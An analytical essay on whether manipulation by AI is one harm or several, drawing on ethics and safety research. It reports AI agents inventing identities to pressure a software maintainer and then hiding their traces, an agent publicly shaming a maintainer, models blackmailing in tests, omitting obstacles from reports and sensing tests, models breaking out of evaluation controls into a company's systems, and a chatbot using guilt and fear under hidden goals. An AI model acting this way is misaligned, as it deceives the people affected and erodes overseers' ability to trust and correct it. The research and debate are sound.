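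The researchers then gave the model four different goals. Only one, which put results above ethics, raised the blackmail rate, and only when it appeared in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. This supports the suspicion that instructions drive much of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the model blackmailed in 11% of runs when it had no goal. The model also seldom remarked that it might be in a test, so it probably wasn't blackmailing because it had recognised one. Size or training makes a difference too, since the much smaller Qwen3-8B, without the extra training, blackmailed in only one of 400 runs.

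Other sceptics doubt that current models have hidden goals for any test to reveal. According to *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, models such as DeepSeek's R1 know a lot about AI training and can reason at length, yet their written reasoning in ordinary training shows no sign of scheming. This was true even of a version whose reasoning nobody had trained to look harmless. This is evidence against the expectation that capable models would scheme by default, but written reasoning can leave things out. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which, when models changed their answers because of a hint, their reasoning disclosed this only 20% to 30% of the time.

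### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a year after *Lessons from a Chimp* appeared, AISI found that its tests of how well AI agents could solve cybersecurity challenges had caused an incident involving real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where outsiders can propose changes and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no resulting harm.

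AISI had run its challenges 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, so the figures don't measure how often such agents try to manipulate people.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. At the time, it didn't consider either risky enough to prevent. It hadn't told the agents to leave people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models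 more likely to break rules, but some agents broke them even when they had the instructions they needed.

Even so, the incident answers part of the objection. The agent came up with its approach itself, and the person it dealt with was real. Nobody had written a corruptible employee into a story, and nobody had suggested contacting a stranger, as the researcher did in the TaskRabbit case.

AISI can't yet say when the agent recognised that it was acting in the real world, or how far it treated the incident as a fictional hacking exercise, where tricking an imaginary opponent is acceptable. The maintainer faced the same pressure either way, but the answer matters for preventing a repeat. An agent that would have stopped once it recognised a real person needs better information about its situation, while one that would have carried on has a more serious fault.

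The incident gives less support to the idea of a system with its own final goals. The agent was trying to finish the task that AISI had set, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of that effort. The agent's only aim of its own was an intermediate one, getting malicious code approved. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert, and no agent tried to talk them out of it. The incident is good evidence for one step in Bostrom's argument, that a capable system may deceive people without being told to when deception would help. Whether a system would do this to protect a goal that its developers wanted to change is still a matter of inference.

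### Evidence from ordinary use

A similar case occurred outside the laboratory. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month, and Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not explicitly ask for this. Susser and colleagues might hesitate to call this manipulation because the pressure was open, but its apparent purpose was to make someone with authority over the agent's work give in.

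Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, rated this the most serious of 698 incidents they collected from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They searched for posts with screenshots or shared chats, and a language model scored each one for signs that a system had acted covertly or against its user's wishes. On a sample of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold.

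Much of the collection has nothing to do with manipulation. It includes coding agents that got round safeguards and deleted files. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score. People choose what to post, screenshots can be fake, and more people may have started using agents during those months. The incidents do show some models disregarding direct instructions. This weakens one of Summerfield and colleagues' reassurances, which is that people can simply tell models what to do if models only misbehave by following instructions.

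Developers' own reports describe quieter forms of deception. In September 2026, Slashdot relayed a news report that OpenAI had disclosed six more instances of AI models acting deceptively (*OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026). The company doubted that the industry had solved these problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, 2026). According to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

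Leaving an obstacle out of a report can be deception under the functional definition if such reports regularly lead people to accept work they would otherwise have questioned. The omission is much less dramatic than blackmail, and it may be only a habit that training rewarded because people prefer good news. But it resembles the shutdown example more closely than the fake identities do, because an operator who never hears about a problem has no reason to step in.

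## The case that it is one harm at different scales

A shopper who buys because of a false countdown timer and an operator who puts off a shutdown because of a misleading report are in similar positions. Something interfered with each person's reasoning, and neither could take this into account. People who see a single harm here think manipulation is wrong because it interferes with reasoning in this way. Whether the source is a designer, a training reward or a system's own aim affects how much danger there is and who is to blame, but not what the person has suffered.

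Doctors think about lead poisoning in much the same way. Lead can reach a child's blood from old paint, a corroded pipe or a poisoner. The source matters a great deal to the plumber and the police, but a doctor who finds the same level of lead in three children will diagnose the same illness in each.

The chatbot that pleads with its user not to go to bed is a similar case. The plea affects her in the same way whether a designer scripted it or training produced it. She may be angrier if she learns that somebody planned it, but a defender of the single-harm view can say that the extra anger is about blame rather than a different harm.

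In their chapter on influence for *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Seliem El-Sayed, Sasha Brown and colleagues describe manipulation in a way that fits this view. They are most concerned with an assistant that undermines a user's deliberation without the user noticing, when one could reasonably expect the result to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. Developers may intend this, or it may result from a badly specified objective, personalisation that leads users to trust the system, or a design meant to keep them engaged. Their example is a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement, which doesn't mention the risks of too much exercise and exploits a user's worries about their body until the user gets injured. This is both an engagement trap of the kind ethicists discuss and a case of what safety researchers would call learning the wrong thing from a reward.

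Blame for manipulation varies with its source. A designer who writes a guilt trip intends to manipulate, while a company that rewards its chatbot for long conversations and never checks what the chatbot has learned is careless. If an agent adopts a manipulative tactic to finish a task, the developer, the business that deployed it and the person who set the task may all share responsibility.

The danger also varies, and not only with the number of people manipulated. A false countdown timer might cost a million shoppers ten dollars each. An agent might mislead only one engineer about a fault, but thousands of people may depend on that engineer's decision.

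The weakest step in the argument is the one from "the same damage" to "the same wrong". El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues begin their list of what matters in judging an influence with the influencer's intent. They count indifference to the other person's interests as well as malice, which covers a careless company. It is less clear how this would cover a system that has no attitude towards the user.

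### How small losses could add up

Anyone who holds the single-harm view also needs to connect a wasted evening with the loss of human control that safety researchers fear. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests one connection. Subtle changes in someone's behaviour can accumulate until the person loses control over the direction of their life. If assistants also shape public opinion and mediate democratic processes, whole communities may become less able to decide things for themselves, even if no system seizes power.

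The reasoning behind the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how a small effect on each person can become a large effect on a group. Suppose 10,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each of them independently gets it right with probability 0.51. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because most of the individual mistakes cancel out. If they all consult an assistant that steers them slightly towards the wrong answer, so that each person's probability falls to 0.49, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Each person would get about two more questions wrong in every 100, which hardly anyone would notice. That two-point change is close to the average effect that DellaVigna and Linos found for government nudges.

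The result depends on the influence pushing everyone in the same direction and on the question being close. If rival assistants pushed people in opposite directions, many of the mistakes would cancel out. If each voter started with a 0.55 probability of being right, the majority would still be right practically every time after the same two-point loss. The argument from accumulation is therefore strongest when a few systems advise most of the population on close questions.

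A more serious difficulty is that people can also lose collective control without anyone manipulating them. El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues warn that quick answers may leave people with less need to develop skills or think critically. If everyone came to rely on an honest and accurate assistant, they might become just as unable to govern themselves. The argument shows how manipulation could lead to the outcome safety researchers fear, but not that the outcome consists of manipulation. The chapter presents that outcome as a possibility and doesn't measure any accumulated effect.

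### A definition that both traditions can use

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the single-harm view its most practical form. Its 20 authors include Daniel Susser, who helped develop the hidden-influence account, and Tom Everitt, who helped develop the diagrams for finding incentives in training. Most of the others worked at Google, and some were academics in London and Edinburgh.

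They call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to subvert or degrade people's autonomy in thinking, or the quality or integrity of their decisions.

Rational persuasion meets only the first condition. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Susser's earlier definition, which requires the influence to be intentional and covert, but their own conditions include neither requirement. Someone can therefore apply these conditions to a chatbot's reply without knowing whether a designer, a fraudster or a training procedure was responsible for it.

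Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or integrity of thought. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves some process harm, though other moral considerations can outweigh that harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but both it and manipulation can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Real conversations often mix rational persuasion and manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites scientific evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body.

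Company policies mostly deal with outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for paying more attention to process. People disagree about which outcomes are harmful, since counting calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight, but they widely agree that manipulation is bad. Outcomes also have many causes, so the process is easier to act on. A conversation also gives a system room to adjust its tactics, or to change someone's mind in steps too small to notice.

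Their remaining argument is an empirical prediction that process harm will cause outcome harm, because people whose judgement has been impaired are more likely to choose badly. If so, a developer could prevent many bad outcomes by finding and removing manipulative behaviour before release. Ethicists and safety researchers would also have reason to study the same process, since ethicists object to it in itself and safety researchers want warning signs they can measure early.

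### Mechanisms and proposed safeguards

El-Sayed and colleagues reviewed research from several disciplines, held workshops with academics and sorted the means of AI persuasion into six mechanisms. They then ranked them by their risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human or an expert | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, threats | Higher |
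| Anthropomorphism | Using a human name, simulating feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattering users, mirroring their behaviour | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Setting defaults, leaving out relevant facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to someone's personality | Lower |

The concern about defaults comes from the debate about nudges. Sycophancy is a familiar worry in safety research, and El-Sayed and colleagues list it under trust and rapport.

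Personalisation ranks last, which may surprise readers of Calo and Yeung. El-Sayed and colleagues reason that fitting an argument to the listener does no harm in itself, since someone who cares about the environment may want to hear how much less a train pollutes than a plane. They accept that personalisation makes other mechanisms more effective, for instance by directing frightening messages at anxious people. They call the ranking inexact and invite others to contest it. The approach also has a limit, because a feature that does little harm to anyone's reasoning on its own can still determine how far the harm spreads.

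The proposed safeguards apply to a model's output or its inner workings, whatever the cause of the manipulation. Testers can have a model play *Make Me Say*, a game in which it tries to get another model to say a particular word without arousing suspicion, or they can try to provoke it into gaslighting or fearmongering. Developers can then instruct the model to avoid these tactics, or train a separate classifier to filter out manipulative replies. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers that detect fearmongering, scapegoating and attempts to alienate one group from another.

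Developers can also penalise manipulation in training, using ratings from people or other AI models. In the longer term, they might be able to look inside a model for the computations that produce manipulative output.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these methods. Instructions are fragile, and a determined attacker can get round classifiers built from only a few examples. Attempts to understand models' inner workings have succeeded mostly on small models and narrow behaviours. Training a model to avoid a behaviour may also make that behaviour easier to elicit with the right prompt, though nobody knows how common this is.

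People who rate a chatbot's replies may not notice that a reply has manipulated them, and may even prefer it because it flatters them. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on such ratings, and the chatbots learned harmful behaviour. When a filter blocked one tactic, some learned a subtler one. A filter does not change the reward, so even people who accept that manipulation is one harm at different scales still need to know its source.

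### When the relationship changes the user

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) applies the single-harm view to the theory of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what they ought to do. Its authors come from Oxford, the UK's AI Safety Institute (as AISI was then called), Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and include Christopher Summerfield, who later criticised research on scheming.

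Developers align a system by specifying human goals for it to learn, then checking its behaviour against those goals and correcting it. For practical reasons, they usually treat the goals as stable, fixed in advance and independent of the system. Kirk and colleagues argue that human preferences are none of these things. People's goals, judgement and sense of identity can all change over a long period of using an assistant. The video app that agitates its users poses the same problem through a feed instead of a conversation. An assistant that gradually changes what its user wants and then supplies it could pass every check against the user's goals.

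Kirk and colleagues call the missing part of the problem socioaffective alignment, which concerns how a system behaves within the social and psychological setting it creates with its user. AI ethics researchers more often study a larger setting, which includes institutions, market power and historical inequalities. Kirk and colleagues think that both matter. They point to aviation, where safety engineers study pilots' mental load and biases as well as the organisations that run the planes.

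Kirk and colleagues expect the problem to grow as assistants become more personalised and more able to act for their users. Psychologists describe close relationships as ones in which the partners depend on each other, neither can be replaced, and past exchanges affect later ones. An assistant with a long memory can give its user a sense of all three. The argument largely doesn't depend on whether the assistant feels anything, because perceiving a relationship is enough to affect the user's behaviour. Kirk and colleagues warn that such relationships may weaken people's ability to control the systems. For example, an engineer who has relied on one assistant for years might be slow to believe that it needs correcting.

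Kirk and colleagues' paper is a theoretical argument. They acknowledge that much of what researchers know about how people interact with computers comes from single-session experiments. The changes they describe would take months to appear.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues turned the shared definition into a test on 10,101 people. Canfer Akbulut and El-Sayed worked on both papers. The test consisted of nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

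Participants first marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In public policy, the question might be whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or its local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other safer. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three conditions:

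- In the explicit steering condition, participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- In the non-explicit steering condition, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to invent information or deceive the participant.
- In the control condition, participants turned over cards with short written arguments. These also favoured one side.

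The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Everyone then marked their opinion again, and the researchers asked them to act on it. Participants could sign a petition or give up part of a real bonus to support a campaign, invest in their chosen fund or try a supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements didn't exist, and the researchers told them so at the end.

To measure process harm, another language model checked every reply in the public policy conversations for eight cues:

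- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, which exaggerate real dangers or invent new ones
- othering and maligning, which means blaming an out-group or giving it negative traits
- encouraging doubt about other people, the news or institutions
- encouraging people to doubt their own memory or perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform to what others think or do
- false urgency or scarcity

Several of these tactics have close equivalents in online shops. Countdown timers create false urgency, confirmshaming appeals to guilt, and messages about what other customers are buying pressure people to conform. A list that experts drew up to protect people's ability to deliberate for themselves overlaps with the one Mathur and colleagues compiled from checkouts, which is some evidence for the single-harm view.

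### What the model did

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning were the most common. Akbulut and colleagues also simulated conversations in which another model played the participant. In these, the rate was 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% with only a hidden goal. The hidden-goal rate was about twelve times the 1.9% found when the model was instructed only to help the participant reach a decision.

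That comparison bears on whether the source of manipulation matters. In the second condition, nobody wrote the guilt trips or asked for them. The model adopted them while pursuing a goal a person had set, much as agents choose intermediate steps in other tasks. The tactics were the same kinds it used on request.

The counts are less reliable than they look. The judging model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with lay reviewers only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases. When experts labelled a small sample of the harder cases, their agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and their agreement with the lay reviewers was slightly below zero. Evidently, even people who have a definition of manipulation in front of them find it hard to decide what counts.

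### What the participants did

In the table below, "strengthened" means a participant who started out neutral or on the model's side moved at least halfway towards complete agreement. "Changed sides" means a participant who started out opposed crossed the midpoint. The percentages come from the study's published counts.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
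| **Public policy** | | | |
| Strengthened opinion | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Strengthened preference | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Strengthened preference | 59% | 50% | 58% |
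| Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Conversation with the model had its largest effects in finance and clear effects on most outcomes in public policy. In health it did little better than the cards, and it did worse than them at strengthening preferences when the model had only a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made it dull on medical subjects, since participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The cards were also more persuasive in health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries, so a company can't safely generalise from tests in just one.

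The instruction to manipulate made a statistically significant difference to only three of the 12 outcomes. These were the strengthening of preferences in finance and both measures of opinion in health. None of the four outcomes in public policy differed significantly, even though the model used cues there more than three times as often when instructed. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model behaves manipulatively (propensity) doesn't reliably predict how well the manipulation works (efficacy), and that developers should measure the two separately.

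The results still suggest that the manipulation had a small effect. Before rounding, the group whose model was instructed to manipulate did at least slightly better on all 12 outcomes. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because the same people contributed to several outcomes. The study was also too small to measure the effect precisely. For petitions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 points worse to 5 points better.

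The contrast between the groups was also weaker than their labels suggest. If the model gave each person five replies and cues appeared independently in each, about 84% of people in the first group would have seen at least one cue, as would about 37% of those in the second. These figures are rough because cues probably cluster in certain conversations.

Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned others. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis that was not corrected for the number of comparisons. A model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, so the appeal may not have caused the resistance.

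### The limits of the comparison

The study's most important limitation is that the cards gave people a few fixed arguments, while the model answered questions and responded to objections. A higher success rate for the model could reflect manipulation, but it could equally reflect more information, closer attention or the ordinary advantages of discussion. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate people the model manipulated from people it convinced.

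For ethical reasons the researchers could not expose anyone to serious harm, so the outcomes involved small bonuses and invented products. They tested one model through text only, and they counted cues only in conversations about public policy. They did not study mental health or companionship, where users may be more vulnerable.

Google DeepMind presents the work as research on misuse. In the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the study as a simulation in which people instruct an AI system to manipulate others. She cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the world, and she links the work to a capability threshold in the company's safety framework. Very similar measurements could help a regulator worried about an investment app that steers its customers.

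### Whether a single harm survives the gap

Someone who locates the harm entirely in the process can accept that propensity and efficacy don't always go together. On El-Sayed and colleagues' account, a guilt trip does process harm even if the person then donates no more than anyone else. But this is hard to reconcile with the reason for calling it a harm, that manipulation damages people's reasoning. If a participant laughs at a clumsy attempt to frighten them and carries on thinking clearly, the attempt hasn't damaged their reasoning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum avoid the problem because they don't count failed attempts as manipulation. In their terms, the 30.3% is a rate of attempts, and nobody knows how many succeeded.

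The gap between manipulative cues and their effects is a bigger problem for the claim that manipulation is one harm at different scales. To place a chatbot's guilt trips and an agent's deception of its operator on one scale, researchers need a way to estimate the size of the danger from the conduct. El-Sayed and colleagues' prediction that process harm causes outcome harm was meant to provide this. In these experiments the link was weak or too small to measure, so a low rate of cues is poor evidence that a model is safe. The argument from accumulation has the same problem, because it adds up changes in people's judgement, and counting tactics doesn't measure the size of those changes.

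A defender of the single-harm view can reply that the researchers counted the wrong thing. Akbulut and colleagues say rational persuasion requires transparent goals, but the model's goal was hidden in both conversation groups. Participants in the finance studies thought they were trying out an investment platform and had no reason to suspect that it would favour one fund. Under the hidden-influence account, the whole conversation was an attempt at manipulation, including the 91.2% of replies in the second group that contained no cue. The similar results in the two groups would then be unsurprising. The cards complicate this reply, because the researchers selected them to favour one side without saying so.

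An experiment could partly settle the question by adding a group whose model discloses at the start which option it was instructed to promote, then makes the same arguments. Comparing that group with the hidden-goal group would show how much the concealment contributes.

The reply strengthens the single-harm view by making it less dependent on lists of tactics. A system with a hidden aim could persuade an operator with carefully chosen true statements, and a filter for the eight cues would not remove any of them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's martini drinker was in the same position as this operator when his friends posted accurate articles about calories for him to find.

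## The case that these are different harms

People who think ethicists and safety researchers are describing different harms can accept that something interfered with both the shopper's reasoning and the operator's, but they consider this the less important part of each case. The shopper loses ten dollars and can blame a company. The operator is dealing with a system whose makers did not expect it to mislead anyone, and her mistake may endanger people who have never heard of her. Some philosophers also doubt that manipulation is the main thing wrong with automated influence.

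### Who has to answer for it

A shop that runs a false countdown timer is guilty of ordinary wrongdoing. Someone on its staff wrote the timer or bought it from a supplier, and a regulator can fine the company. When the agent in AISI's tests invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting its code, no person had chosen that tactic. The agent's conduct looks more like an accident with dangerous machinery than a swindle, which might put it in a different moral category.

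Many critics of the industry distrust this contrast because they think it excuses companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) replied, objecting to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds". DAIR (2023) argued that such language makes people think there is a sentient being behind the text and so misattributes agency: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

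The dispute returned in 2026, after OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on how the models behaved, rather than on the design environment and management's decisions, risk helping the company defend itself.

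Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, goes further and denies that AI can take independent actions. Writing about later incidents, in which agents got into Australian and US government databases, he says that OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted them from doing so, based on the wording of a post by the company's chief executive. That explanation doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI says the models circumvented its controls, though this is the company's own account. These were hacking cases, but the same dispute would arise over a chatbot that learned to frighten its users.

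A company's claim that it didn't know what its AI system would do is a useful defence only where liability depends on what the company intended or knew. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, points to a possible loophole of this kind in the US anti-hacking law, which punishes people who access a computer intentionally or knowingly. According to Carroll and colleagues, rigging a financial market is an offence in the United States only if someone meant to do it, while the United Kingdom has no such requirement. Most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require intent either, but courts still treat proof of it as important evidence.

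California's AB 316 rules out part of this defence. In civil cases, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it acted autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. Safety research may help the critics with the second argument, because a developer who trains a chatbot on its users' ratings will find it harder to call manipulation unforeseeable when published experiments have already produced it.

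Carroll and colleagues write about manipulation that no designer planned, but they say that they are "emphatically *not* absolving designers", who remain responsible for safety even as their systems become harder to predict. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post based on a longer paper, takes a similar view. In its invented example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to find videos that will interest people, and it learns to show them propaganda for insurrection alongside advertisements for guns. The post calls the algorithm the manipulator, because the engineer intended nothing of the kind, but says that companies must take proper precautions before they release such algorithms.

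These positions are consistent because explaining what caused a behaviour is different from deciding who is responsible for it. If a dog slips its lead and bites a child, the owner may have to pay for the stitches even though the dog caused the injury. Loris Degioanni, the technology chief of a security company, makes a similar distinction in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. He says people set an agent's goals and give it the means to pursue them, and the agent decides how to reach them. He thinks much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps that people left in their instructions.

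The critics could reply that, whatever researchers intend, the public will hear "the AI did it". That may happen, but so far the word "rogue" doesn't seem to have protected anyone from blame. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that an unlikely coalition wants to make AI companies legally responsible for attacks that happened without their knowledge. The inquiries may still end as Nguyen and colleagues fear.

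Differences in blame are therefore real, but they don't show that people suffer different harms. The distinction between planned and unplanned influence doesn't separate the two fields either, because the personalised feeds that Yeung criticises also learn their tactics in training. The contrast is sharper for a system that nobody can stop any longer. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* suggests that the law can deal with many of an agent's mistakes, and that harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control. A court could still find somebody liable for such a system, but that person couldn't obey an order to switch it off.

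### Who is harmed

Another argument for treating these as different harms is that they have different victims. A shop that deceives a customer harms that customer. If an AI system talks an operator out of a shutdown, she may lose nothing personally, but the system has used her as a means to something that endangers everybody.

Both cases involve using someone as a means, so this doesn't distinguish them. Sunstein objected to manipulation in general because it treats people as instruments of someone else's will, and a fake countdown timer uses the shopper as a means to a sale.

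The danger to other people is a better candidate, and two changes to the operator's case show why. Suppose first that leaving the system on put nobody at risk. The system still tampered with a decision that was hers to make, so it wronged her on the account that Susser and colleagues defend. Now suppose that the system left her alone and instead fed false readings to an automatic monitor that would otherwise have shut it down. The public would face as much danger as if the system had persuaded her, but it would have manipulated no one.

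Tampering with someone's judgement and putting people in danger are separate harms, because either can happen without the other. An operator suffers both when a dangerous system persuades her not to shut it down. The system has interfered with her judgement, and she is one of the people it endangers.

This is a sound argument that there are two harms, but it doesn't show that each field is concerned with a different one. Manipulation often does most of its damage to someone other than the person manipulated. A lawyer who misleads a judge wrongs the judge, but the innocent defendant who goes to prison has a much stronger complaint. The operator, like the judge, decides on behalf of others. So does a voter, to a lesser degree, and Susser and colleagues object to hidden influence over voters partly because everyone has to live with the result.

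An ordinary product that isn't trying to avoid a shutdown can also manipulate one person and mainly harm others. Carroll and colleagues discuss feedback tampering, in which a system influences its user to give feedback that raises the system's reward without benefiting the user. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer loses very little, but if the developer trains the next version on that rating, other people later get worse advice.

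Safety researchers mostly write about the consequences of the operator's mistake and say little about the wrong done to her. That priority is reasonable given what the consequences could be, and it is compatible with thinking that she has been wronged.

### How much harm counts

The two fields also differ on how bad an influence must be before it matters. For an ethicist, one deceived shopper is enough. Consumer law often works with similarly small cases. It asks whether a practice would mislead a reasonable person, which doesn't require proof of a catastrophe. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that this test breaks down online when a company aims an advertisement at one particular person at one particular moment.

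Safety frameworks address much larger harms. King linked Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments to the company's framework, which defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. A false timer on a shoe shop's website would fall far below that threshold.

A threshold alone shows only what an institution has decided to spend its time on. A tax office that doesn't pursue debts under $50 still regards $40 as a debt. Thresholds also differ within user protection. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative and deceptive systems only where significant harm is at stake, a much higher threshold than the loss of ten dollars.

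Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, is concerned that this bar lets through harm from chatbots that offer therapy or emotional support. He argues that such a chatbot could reinforce a user's low mood over weeks, months or years, through conversations that each seem insignificant. Suppose each evening's chat lowers a user's wellbeing by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, with no recovery in between. If the law counts a loss of 10 points as significant, no single evening comes close, but 100 evenings reach the bar. Krook acknowledges that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but he doubts that it will prevent this kind. He also doubts that labelling the chatbot as a machine will help, since some evidence suggests that such labels increase people's trust. In this example the same process produces first the small harm and later the severe one, which supports the single-harm view.

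The argument from size is stronger if the scale of an influence changes the wrong itself. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue for something like this in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence?* (2022). They describe "stochastic manipulation", in which each attempt has a small chance of working on any one person but the attempts together move the group. They think that the chance of success affects how badly a manipulator wrongs each individual, and they argue that the opposite assumption leads to an absurd result.

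Suppose one company sends Bea a message that is almost certain to sway her, and it does. Another company sends 25 people a message with a 1 in 25 chance of swaying each of them, and it sways only Ben. Benn and Lazar argue that Ben has a weaker complaint than Bea. The effect on his autonomy is just as great, but making an attempt that will probably fail shows less disrespect than making one that is almost certain to work. They hold that an attempt with a low chance of success can't be very much less wrong when it fails than when it succeeds. So if Ben's complaint were as strong as Bea's, the other 24 people would have complaints nearly as strong as hers. That is implausible, because the message did nothing to them.

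Susser and colleagues could resist the step about failed long shots, because in their view a failed attempt isn't manipulation. The company also may not have been taking much of a chance. If it sends the message to a million people, it can be confident of swaying about 40,000 of them, even though it can't say which ones.

If Benn and Lazar are right, though, a company could influence a whole country without giving any one person a serious grievance. The wrong would then be that a few people had acquired the ability to do it. This harm differs in kind from the shopper's, but it comes from the same sort of commercial system that ethicists study.

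### Whether manipulation is the right word

Benn and Lazar define "automated influence" as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions meant to shape their behaviour, such as personalised advertising, search results and feeds. They examine the common complaints that it invades privacy, exploits users and manipulates them. Each complaint has what they call an interactional version, about what one party does to another, and a structural version, about the social arrangements that all the interactions add up to. They think critics rely too much on the interactional versions and that the structural ones are usually stronger.

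A model can make reliable predictions after training on data from as little as a fifth of the population. Once enough people have agreed to share their data, a company can make much the same guesses about someone who refused. Asking each user for consent can't solve this privacy problem, because one user's answer has almost no effect on what the company can predict.

Exploitation works similarly. One person's data is practically worthless, so a free search engine looks like a fair exchange. Benn and Lazar compare users to millions of people who each own a piece of a valuable jigsaw puzzle, with many duplicates, and sell their pieces to a collector who has the resources to assemble it. No seller has obviously made a bad bargain, but the collector ends up with the whole picture, which stands for wealth, knowledge about whole populations and the power to decide how to use it.

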